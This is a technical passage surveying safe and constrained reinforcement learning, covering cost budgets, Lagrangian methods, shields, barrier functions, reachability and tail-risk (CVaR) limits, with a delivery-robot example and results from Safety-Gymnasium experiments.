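Researchers measure violations during training in two ways. Over N episodes with policies π₁ to π_N, the total excess is either

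Σ [J_C(πₙ) − d] or Σ max[J_C(πₙ) − d, 0]

Episodes below the limit offset those above it in the first sum but not in the second. In 100 trips of the repeating cycle of one shortcut and four safe trips, the 20 shortcut trips are each 4 steps over the budget and the 80 safe trips are each 1 step under it. The first sum is therefore 0 and the second is 80.

In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues argue that letting safe episodes cancel out violations in others isn't safe in practice. They give a Lagrangian algorithm whose total violation over N episodes, counted without cancellation, grows only as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average violation per episode falls to about a tenth. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*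 (2024), earlier algorithms of this type could be fully unsafe in half of all episodes. With the paper's own method, the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size approaches zero.

An agent can do better if it starts with a policy known to be comfortably within the limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that it can learn with no violations, with a probability as close to 1 as the operator chooses. If such a policy exists but is not known, the total violation can still stay below a fixed bound, however long training lasts.

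Even the total without cancellation uses each policy's expected cost, so a robot that takes the shortcut with probability 0.2 has no violation by either measure. An operator who objects to those shortcut trips needs a limit on each run or each step.

### Choosing the cost and the budget

All these methods take the cost signal and the budget as given. If the cost is the number of prohibited steps, every prohibited step counts the same. Suppose the robot finds a third route that takes 15 steps, one of them through a playground. This route earns 85 points at a cost of 1, so it fits the budget and beats the mixture that earned 83. The robot would then cross the playground on every trip, even if the operator had set the budget with empty lawns in mind.

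The multiplier can help an operator check the budget. With the original two routes, each prohibited step added to the budget raises the mean return by 3 points, up to the 5 steps of the shortcut. An operator who thinks a prohibited step does more than 3 points of harm should set the budget at 0, and one who thinks it does less should set it at 5. A budget of 1 makes sense only if the limit is set externally, such as by a permit, or if the harm per step increases with the number of steps.

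If the budget is exactly zero, no policy can satisfy the limit with room to spare, because the cost can't be negative, so Slater's condition fails. The ordinary update can also never lower the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily the cost is penalized, because the cost is never below the budget. Each time a robot strays onto prohibited ground during training, the multiplier rises, and a very high multiplier can leave the reward with almost no influence on what the robot learns.

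## How can a limit hold in every run or at every step?

A robot that averages one prohibited step per trip can take five on a single trip. Some limits must not be breached even once. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot's maximum torque, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware, and the minimum distance between a self-driving car and whatever is around it. To keep such a limit, an agent has to avoid states in which every available action leads to a breach.

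### From average limits to certain ones

Wachi and colleagues describe seven common ways to state a safety limit. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, d is the limit, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the lowest limit of each kind that a delivery robot meets, without discounting, if it takes the shortcut at random on one trip in five.

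| What the operator limits | Condition | Lowest limit the robot meets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | 1 |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ unsafe)] ≤ d | 1 |
| Chance of any unsafe step | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ d | 0.2 |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | 0.2 for five steps, then 0 |
| Total cost of every run | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | 5 |
| Cost at every step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | 1 |
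| Cost at every step, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | 1 for five steps, then 0 |

If the robot took the shortcut on only one trip in a million, it would meet much lower limits on expected cost or on the chance of an unsafe step. But it would not meet lower limits that must hold with probability 1, because a trip with five prohibited steps would still be possible.

Some of these limits are special cases of others. An unsafe step counts as a cost of 1, and a fixed limit is a changing limit with the same value at every step. Changing limits are also useful on their own, for example when a car moves between speed zones. Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on a run's total cost can always be rewritten as a changing limit on each step, but the new limit depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated.

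### The chance of ever entering an unsafe state

Control engineers call a limit on the probability of any violation a joint chance constraint. It is hard to enforce directly because that probability isn't the sum of the probabilities of a violation at each step. Once a robot has strayed onto prohibited ground, a second prohibited step doesn't make the trip any more likely to contain a violation.

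A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is easier to handle and errs on the side of caution. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ Σ P(sₜ is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps]

The bound is loose when unsafe steps come in groups. For the robot that takes the shortcut on one trip in five, the probability of at least one unsafe step is 0.2, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1. If an operator tries to keep the probability at or below 0.2 by limiting the expected number to 0.2, the robot can take the shortcut on only 4 per cent of trips, and its mean return falls from 83 points to 80.6. As with the probability of ruin, the bound is reliable only without discounting.

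The two sides are equal if each run ends at the first error state, as it does in the method of Geibel and Wysotzki. Their algorithm maximises

wV(x) − ρ(x)

where V is the expected return from state x and ρ is the probability of entering an error state. The weight w starts at 0, so the agent first learns the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. The algorithm then raises w in small steps, with more training after each, until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

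Geibel and Wysotzki tested their algorithm on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, and limited the risk of entering an error state to 13 per cent. The policy with the highest value exceeded this limit when it started from either of two squares. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, with a policy that met the limit from all 25 squares outside the error states. The agent learns the risks by entering error states during training, so the limit applies only to the finished policy. The method is a heuristic, and Geibel and Wysotzki could not guarantee that it would converge on this grid.

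### Carrying the remaining budget

An agent can keep the total cost of every run within a budget if it knows how much is left. Suppose the budget is 3 and the next three steps cost 1, 1 and 2. After the first two steps, 1 is left, so the third step would exceed the budget.

| Step | Budget before | Cost | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The third step breaks the limit because it costs 2 when only 1 is left. If costs are never negative, a run stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining before it. With a discount factor γ, the remaining budget z changes to

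z′ = (z − c)/γ

At γ = 0.9, the same costs take it from 3 to 2.22, 1.36 and −0.71.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds z, the remaining budget, to the state. The agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or more, and a fixed penalty at every step once z is negative. Any ordinary learning algorithm can train on this modified problem, and the agent can learn to be more careful as its budget runs down.

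The period a budget covers matters as much as its size. With a budget of 1 prohibited step per trip, the delivery robot can never take the shortcut, so it earns 80 points a trip. With a budget of 5 prohibited steps for every five trips, it can take the shortcut once and the safe route four times. It averages 83 points a trip, as much as the robot that chose at random, and never exceeds the five-trip budget.

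Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost keeps every run within budget with probability 1. A computer must use a finite penalty, so the agent may accept a breach if it is unlikely enough. When the task was to balance a double pendulum, fewer runs went over budget as the penalty rose from 0 to 100, but the number increased again at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large numbers disrupted training.

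They first tested the method on swinging up a single pendulum with a budget of 30. For each of three learning algorithms, they trained five policies and ran each one 100 times. All of these runs stayed within the budget, whereas some runs of CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it. This doesn't establish that the limit holds with probability 1, because even if all 500 runs per algorithm were independent, the chance of a breach could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

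The double pendulum experiment showed that an average limit can fail in individual runs even when actions have no random effects. CPO and a Lagrangian method met the budget of 40 on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and prioritizing the task from others. The policies that tracked the remaining budget did best overall. With the penalty but without the remaining budget in its state, the agent left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

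On a harder Safety Gym task with a budget of 20, a few Sauté RL runs still broke the limit. CPO and the Lagrangian method broke it regularly but earned more reward on average. The comparison is less favourable to Sauté RL than it looks, because the researchers set the budget at the average cost of an agent trained without any limit. The other two methods limit only the average cost, so they could meet that budget while giving up little reward.

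### Why forbidding only the bad state is too late

Another approach is to check each action before the agent takes it. The check has to look further ahead than the next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge.

Suppose that at each step the car can raise its speed by 1 metre per step, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and then moves at the new speed for that step. If it brakes as hard as it can from speed 10, it moves 9 metres, then 8, and so on, so it needs 45 metres to stop.

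A filter can intervene too late if it forbids only actions that would take the car over the edge on the next step. When the car is 20 metres from the edge at speed 10, the filter blocks nothing, because even accelerating would move the car only 11 metres. If the car then brakes for two steps, the filter still has not blocked any action, but the car is 3 metres from the edge at speed 8. Its next move will be 7, 8 or 9 metres, so every action takes it over the edge.

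A car at speed v can stop in time only if its distance x from the edge satisfies

x ≥ v(v − 1)/2

A filter that allows only actions after which this is still true always leaves the car a way to stop.

### Shields built from logical rules

Alshiekh and colleagues build such a filter, which they call a shield, from a set of rules and a simplified model of the environment. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, at the next step or eventually. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The model uses ranges instead of probabilities. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out.

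An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can keep the rules for ever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is one of these. In the tank example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

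The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace any unsafe action the agent chooses. Replacing actions also works with an agent that has finished training. But an agent trained this way may keep choosing unsafe actions because the shield always corrects them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield received information about walls within 60 pixels, and the car needed only about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed, even during training, and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end.

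The shields in these experiments did not reduce final performance. On the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, and the shielded agents found it sooner. A shield that allows every safe policy does not lower the highest achievable reward if the best policy is safe.

### Shields when the probabilities are uncertain

Many useful actions carry a small risk, and a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would forbid them all. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability that a run ever breaks the rules. Its shield tracks how much of the allowed probability is left, much as Sauté RL tracks cost. Before each action, the shield assigns a limit to each possible next state. The average of these limits can't exceed the remaining probability, and no state's limit can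 be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state.

Suppose the operator allows the delivery robot a 5 per cent chance of destruction over its whole life, and each trip through the crowd has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. If the remaining allowed chance is y before a trip and the robot survives, it is (y − 0.01)/0.99 afterwards. After five trips, about 0.1 per cent remains, which is less than the risk of a sixth trip, so the robot uses the safe route from then on.

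The operator rarely knows the true risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to estimate a range for each transition probability, and they design their shield for the worst values in those ranges. The table shows a simplified calculation for the crowd route, using the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval and the same 5 per cent lifetime limit.

| Trips sampled | Robots destroyed | Upper estimate of risk | Crowd trips allowed, upper estimate | Crowd trips allowed, observed rate |
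|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 31% | 0 | No limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 2 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1.15% | 4 | 5 |

After ten samples with no accidents, a shield based on the observed accident rate would always let the robot go through the crowd. The cautious shield forbids the route until it has more data. The published method is more cautious than this calculation because its 95 per cent confidence must hold for all the transition probabilities at once.

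The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Wherever the method could produce a shield, the agent met the safety requirement. On one version of Pac-Man, the ranges from small samples were too wide for any shield to meet it. Agents with shields based on observed rates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement with small and moderate samples. As the number of samples grew, agents with the method's cautious shields earned nearly as much as those with a shield based on the true probabilities.

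Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs. That is enough to reveal a badly unsafe policy but not to confirm a safety level such as 99 per cent, so the guarantee depends on the proof. The proof requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, or to assume a minimum probability for each, because an event that never appears in the samples may still be possible. The samples came from a simulator. Collecting them with a real robot would mean trying dangerous actions before there was a shield to block them.

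### Barrier functions and reachability

A control barrier function assigns each state a safety margin h, which is zero or more in the states the agent may enter. A filter then allows an action only if

h(s′) ≥ (1 − k) h(s)

where k is between 0 and 1. The margin can therefore shrink by at most a share k at each step. If the agent's action fails the test, the filter typically substitutes the closest action that passes.

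For the car, a suitable margin is h = x − v(v − 1)/2, the distance that would be left after full braking. Braking leaves this margin unchanged, keeping the same speed reduces it by v, and accelerating reduces it by 2v + 1. The table shows how far from the edge a car at speed 10 has to be before each filter allows an action.

| Filter | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 11 m | 10 m | 9 m |
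| Shield | 66 m | 55 m | 45 m |
| Barrier function, k = 0.2 | 150 m | 95 m | 45 m |

At k = 1, the barrier function gives the same distances as the shield. A lower k makes the filter intervene earlier, which leaves more room for model errors but slows the car.

The designer also has to find a suitable margin. For the car, the simpler margin x − v² would be safe, but at speed 10 it would rule out every distance below 100 metres, although 45 metres is enough. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) make a similar objection to control methods that depend on a function formulated in advance, saying that these methods result in conservative safe regions.

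Reachability analysis calculates the margin instead. The value of a state is the smallest distance from the edge that the car will ever have if it acts as well as possible from then on:

V(s) = min[x(s), max V(s′)]

The maximum is over the car's actions. The formula resembles the Bellman equation but keeps the worst moment of a run instead of adding up rewards. If V(s) is zero or more, the car can still stay safe. Here V(s) equals x − v(v − 1)/2, the same margin as before. If the environment can interfere, the calculation uses the worst possible next state. A car at speed 10 whose brakes might fail for one step needs 55 metres instead of 45. The calculation has to cover every combination of position and speed, so it takes a very long time when the state has many variables.

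Researchers have combined both methods with learning, and Kushwaha and colleagues cite two examples. Cheng and colleagues used barrier functions to enforce actuator limits while an agent learned. Fisac and colleagues developed a reachability framework that guarantees a system stays within limits, such as a quadrotor's altitude range.

In a random environment, there may be no state from which the agent can stay safe for certain. Lin and colleagues therefore measure how quickly the chance of remaining safe declines:

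lim (1/n) log P(safe for n steps) as n → ∞

For a delivery robot that always goes through the crowd, this rate is log 0.99, or about −0.01 per trip. A rate of zero means a system with finitely many states can stay safe indefinitely. An emergency controller tries to bring the rate as close to zero as possible, assuming that a second controller, which handles the task, takes the worst actions. The task controller minimises its average cost, calculated as if the system never leaves the safe states. If the emergency controller can't bring the rate to zero, that average leaves out the failures that will eventually happen.

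### Safe during training or only afterwards

The methods differ in when their guarantees apply and in what the designer has to know.

| Method | Does the guarantee cover training? | What the method needs | What happens if no safe action remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted risk (Geibel and Wysotzki) | No | Runs that include errors | The run ends in an error state |
| Budget in the state (Sauté RL) | No | A cost signal and a budget | The agent carries on and receives the penalty |
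| Shield from rules | Yes | All the changes the environment can make | This can't happen if the model is right |
| Shield from samples | Yes, at the chosen confidence | Samples of every action and the possible transitions | The method can't produce a shield |
| Barrier function | Yes | A valid margin and the effect of each action on it | The filter can take the action that misses the condition by least |
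| Reachability | Yes | The effects of actions and disturbances | The agent can take the action with the highest value |

The form of the limit partly explains these differences. A filter can check a limit on each step before the agent acts, but a policy's average cost becomes clear only after many runs. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, seven of the eight methods for a fixed limit at every step have a guarantee that covers training. Of the 18 methods that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, only one has such a guarantee.

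A guarantee during training holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Under that condition, a shield never runs out of safe actions, because it lets the agent enter only states that have one. In the water-tank example, the algorithm counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent. If 3 litres flowed into the tank in one second, which the model rules out, the shield would allow every action from then on. An operator would probably prefer the shield to close the valve and raise an alarm.

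### What certainty costs

Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with probability 1 usually lower the reward. For the delivery robot, a limit on every trip lowered the reward by 3 points a trip.

In some environments, an agent can be certain of staying within a limit only if it gives up all the reward it could earn. Suppose the car's brakes have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing at each step. However far the car is from the edge, the brakes could keep failing until it goes over, so the car could never move if the limit had to hold with probability 1. If the operator accepts a one-in-a-million chance of going over the edge during a stop, the car can drive at speed 10 as long as it starts braking at least 85 metres away.

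## Does controlling one risk control the others?

Controlling one of the three risks usually doesn't reduce the other two, and it can make them worse. The delivery robot example shows this with four routes whose probabilities are all known. In tests on simulated robots, which have to learn from samples, a strict enough limit on average cost also controlled the worst runs on some tasks. On other tasks, stricter limits stopped the robot from doing its job, and the worst runs stayed bad.

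### Four routes, five criteria

The table shows the score for a single trip by each route. The variance penalty is 0.05 points per unit of variance, and β for entropic risk is also 0.05.

| Criterion | Safe | Drawbridge | Crowd | Shortcut | Choice | Choice if the shortcut is banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 80 | 80 | 89.1 | 95 | Shortcut | Crowd |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | 80 | 63.8 | 85.1 | 95 | Shortcut | Crowd |
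| Entropic risk | 80 | 72.8 | 77.3 | 95 | Shortcut | Safe |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 80 | 62 | 81 | 95 | Shortcut | Crowd |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 80 | 62 | 0 | 95 | Shortcut | Safe |

The shortcut ranks first under all five criteria because it returns 95 every time. Being more cautious about low returns can't keep the robot off prohibited ground, since the shortcut never produces them.

Banning the shortcut solves that problem, but it makes a robot that maximises expected return switch from a route that never destroys it to one that destroys it on one trip in a hundred. The variance penalty doesn't prevent this, because it lowers the crowd route's score by only 4 points. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 also chooses the crowd route, by one point.

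Ruling out destruction does not limit variance either. If the operator forbade both the shortcut and the crowd, a robot that maximises expected return would take the drawbridge for one extra point per trip, however much the returns varied.

### A limit per trip and a limit per lifetime

The operator could limit the chance of destruction directly, say to 0.5 per cent per trip. With the shortcut banned, the best policy within that limit goes through the crowd on a random half of trips and averages 84.55 points. Its chance of surviving 200 trips is

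0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 63 per cent of these robots are gone by then, although none exceeded the limit. Their average total is about 10,700 points, compared with 16,000 for robots that always take the safe route. To give the robot a 95 per cent chance of surviving 200 trips, the operator would have to set the limit at about 0.026 per cent per trip, which would let the robot go through the crowd on only about one trip in 39.

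The length of a run matters just as much for CVaR. At α = 0.1, the crowd route scores slightly higher than the safe route when a run is one trip, but far lower when a run is 200 trips. Over 200 trips, the worst tenth of robots that always use the crowd route are destroyed within about the first 11 trips and average roughly 420 points, while the safe route earns 16,000.

Lin and colleagues show that survival can itself be written as an exponential risk score. Let c be the logarithm of the chance of staying safe at each step. Then

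P(safe for n steps) = E[exp(c₁ + … + cₙ)]

where the average is over a modified process that makes only safe moves. On the crowd route, c is log 0.99 on every trip, which gives a 13 per cent chance of surviving 200 trips. An exponential score can therefore control ruin if it is applied to survival instead of points. Their safety guarantee requires that some emergency policy can keep the system safe for certain. It covers only the policy that the algorithm eventually converges to, so it does not apply to exploration or to a policy taken from a training run of limited length.

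### Average limits and the worst tenth of runs

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested whether limits on average cost control the worst runs of trained agents. It used three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, in which a simulated robot has to reach targets while avoiding hazards. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a total cost budget of 25.

The study tested five algorithms. Three add a Lagrange multiplier to a standard learning method, either soft actor-critic (SAC), trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) or PPO. The other two are CPO and a simpler relative, FOCOPS. The study ran each final policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs. This average is the CVaR of cost at α = 0.1, so higher values are worse.

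| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
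| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine rows the mean cost was also over budget, at 47 to 87, so the mean alone was enough to show that those policies were unsafe.

Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the mean cost limit of 25 but still had a bad tail, with the worst tenth of its episodes producing about 73 per cent of its total cost. It also earned only about a ninth of the best return on that task, so it was barely reaching its targets. Its mean cost of 19 is an average over three training runs, one of which could have exceeded the limit.

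A later test on the PointPush1 task produced two similar cases. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, while another algorithm had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. Both had returns of about zero. A policy can therefore meet its cost limit and still have a dangerous tail, but no policy in these navigation tests did so while also performing well at its task.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained each of seven algorithms five times on each of five tasks. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the limit on mean cost while their CVaR exceeded it. This is only a rough guide to how common the problem is, because they designed the cost signal themselves, with occasional spikes, and tested each policy on only 20 episodes. With so few episodes, the CVaR for the worst 5 per cent is just the cost of the single worst episode.

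### When a limit on the mean is enough

Because costs can't be negative, a low enough average does limit the tail:

CVaR of cost ≤ mean cost/α

The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the mean cost of all episodes. It reaches that maximum when all the other episodes have zero cost. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, ten episodes in a hundred have a cost of 100 each and the rest have zero, so the mean is 10 and the worst tenth averages 100. A mean of 2.5 or less would guarantee that the worst tenth averages no more than 25.

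An operator can try to keep the worst outcomes within a limit by training the agent with a lower limit on mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming trained two running robots with mean limits of 25, 10 and 5, then checked whether the tail cost, measured over the worst tenth of cases, stayed within 25. With a limit of 10, SAC-Lagrangian had no tail cost on the HalfCheetah robot and a return of 1,693. With a limit of 5, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian both had no tail cost on the Hopper robot, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319. None of the three limits kept PPO-Lagrangian's tail cost within 25 on HalfCheetah. Each result comes from a single training run.

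### Why stricter limits failed in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming also examined 38 training runs with four stricter kinds of constraint, 29 of them on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts whether the robot can stay safe from its current state. In one version, the robot maximises return where it can and reduces the danger everywhere else.
- Budget as state (4 runs) tells the robot how much of its cost budget is left, as in Sauté RL.
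- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) sets the price of cost from the ten most recent training episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- A tail-cost critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost of each action and penalises the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, the return fell towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, that cost was between 200 and 420 under the two kinds of constraint tested.

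One possible explanation is that the hazards lie where the robot needs to go, so a penalty for approaching them also discourages the robot from doing the task. Tetteh and Fleming say their results don't isolate the cause.

The position of the hazards probably isn't the whole explanation. A robot that started clear of fixed hazards and never moved would have a return of about zero and no cost, so a policy with the same return and a cost tail of 130 is worse than standing still. Training therefore failed to find even an easy safe policy, and its failure to find a useful one doesn't show that none exists. Each of the 38 configurations also had only one training run.

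### Why running robots did better

Tetteh and Fleming then tested an algorithm called OQ-SAC on four navigation and four locomotion tasks. It penalises the highest predicted costs of each action. While collecting data, it also shifts its actions towards ones that might turn out better than its critics predict. It violated the tail limit on all four navigation tasks but did much better on the locomotion tasks.

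| Robot | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian tail cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC met the tail limit in every training run on the first three robots and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The other Walker2d run had a tail of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit in every run on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in at least one run on every robot, even on those where its average tail was below 25.

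The cost in these tasks counts the steps on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. The robot can often slow down a little and keep earning reward, so safety and performance conflict less than in tasks where it must avoid hazards. In a separate set of 200 test episodes, the HalfCheetah policy stayed within the cost budget every time, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes were both safe and high-return, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost no reward.

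This success did not depend on the tail penalty. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on predicted mean cost, the agent still met the tail limit in all three runs on HalfCheetah and Hopper. It also earned more reward on Hopper, 1,246 compared with 877. Keeping the tail penalty but removing the shift in exploration gave equally safe results. Both versions kept the same hand-picked penalty weight for each task, which may have mattered more than the tail penalty or the exploration shift.

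Most of these results come from three training runs, and each tail estimate uses ten episodes. A method that produces a safe policy in only half of all training runs would still have a one in eight chance of producing one in all three. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the type of cost, because every locomotion task had a speed limit and every navigation task had hazards.

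One further test varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 while keeping OQ-SAC's settings fixed.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, more episodes stayed within budget than with one, but the tail cost was almost three times as high because the few bad episodes were much worse. Even with one hazard, the tail cost exceeded its limit. However, the penalty was only 0.06 points per unit of predicted cost, so a predicted cost of 40 would take 2.4 points off a score of about 28. The researchers did not try a higher penalty in this experiment, and they trained only once per setting.

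### Methods that limit the tail of the cost

Several algorithms limit the cost of high-cost runs instead of the mean cost. They differ mainly in how they estimate rare costs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes three earlier ones. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. Trust region CVaR uses an upper bound on CVaR and achieves almost no violations, while CVaR-constrained policy optimisation learns quantiles, but neither can reuse data from earlier policies efficiently. The paper's own method combines quantiles with a learning algorithm that can reuse such data.

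With Tetteh and Fleming's version of WCSAC, the worst tenth of Hopper episodes still had an average cost of 179.8. On Ant, the method met the tail limit in every run, but its return was −683.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a generalised Pareto curve to the costs above a threshold. Their algorithm, EVO, then requires

mean cost + a high quantile of the excess ≤ d

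Suppose half of runs cost more than the mean, and the amounts by which they exceed it follow a generalised Pareto distribution with σ = 5 and ξ = 0.25. To keep 95 per cent of runs within a budget of 25, the mean cost has to be at most about 9.4. EVO therefore works like a stricter cap on the mean cost that adjusts to the shape of the tail. It limits a quantile, so it doesn't restrict how costly the remaining 5 per cent of runs can be.

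Gao and colleagues bound the expected violation after each update and prove that EVO is less likely to exceed the limit than methods based on the mean. But EVO uses the mean cost as its threshold, which may be too low for the Pareto curve to fit well. The way it reuses old data can also distort the tail. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, which keeps the average correct but can change the spread. If every run costs 10 and the ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the adjusted costs are 5 and 15, even though the actual costs don't vary.

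A tail limit can also make an agent too cautious to learn. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path usually costs less, but a guard occasionally appears and raises its cost far above the limit. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit. A risk-neutral agent took the short path. WCSAC, which limits tail cost, took neither path, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one and never explored enough to correct the estimate.

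The ORAC algorithm trains several critics and explores actions whose reward might be higher, or cost lower, than the average prediction. It found the long path. However, because ORAC deliberately uses optimistic cost estimates while exploring, the agent may break the limit during training. OQ-SAC is an adaptation of ORAC.

Mortensen and Talebi note that CVaR belongs to the same family of risk measures as entropic risk and the mean-variance criterion. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses this family for constraints. In its Safety-Gymnasium tests, the agent trained without the official cost and instead kept the CVaR of its speed within a limit. Such a limit reduces violations only to the extent that high speed causes them.

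*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the costs of recent episodes depart from an acceptable distribution specified by the designer, rather than estimating the tail directly. The next update improves reward if the departure is small and only reduces cost if it is large. The paper proves that each new policy keeps its risk within the chosen level with high probability, provided that the update is small enough and the test strict enough.

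They compared it with other methods on PointGoal1, again with a budget of 25, but trained for 10 million steps rather than the 1 million Tetteh and Fleming had used. The table covers the last fifth of training. Simmer is a variant of Sauté RL that changes the budget gradually as the agent learns.

| Method | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 |
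| Sauté RL | 56.3% | 14.26 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 |

This suggests that the failures on PointGoal1 may be avoidable, since SteinGate kept nearly all its episodes within budget and still earned a useful return. It doesn't show that SteinGate would pass the tail test. If the 1.3 per cent of episodes over budget cost 500 each, those episodes alone would add 65 to the average cost of the worst tenth. SteinGate also treats a cost of 26 the same as one of 500, because it counts every cost above the limit as equal to the limit. On another task it worked with as few as eight episodes per update, but about two-thirds of batches that small would contain no example of an event that occurs in 5 per cent of episodes.

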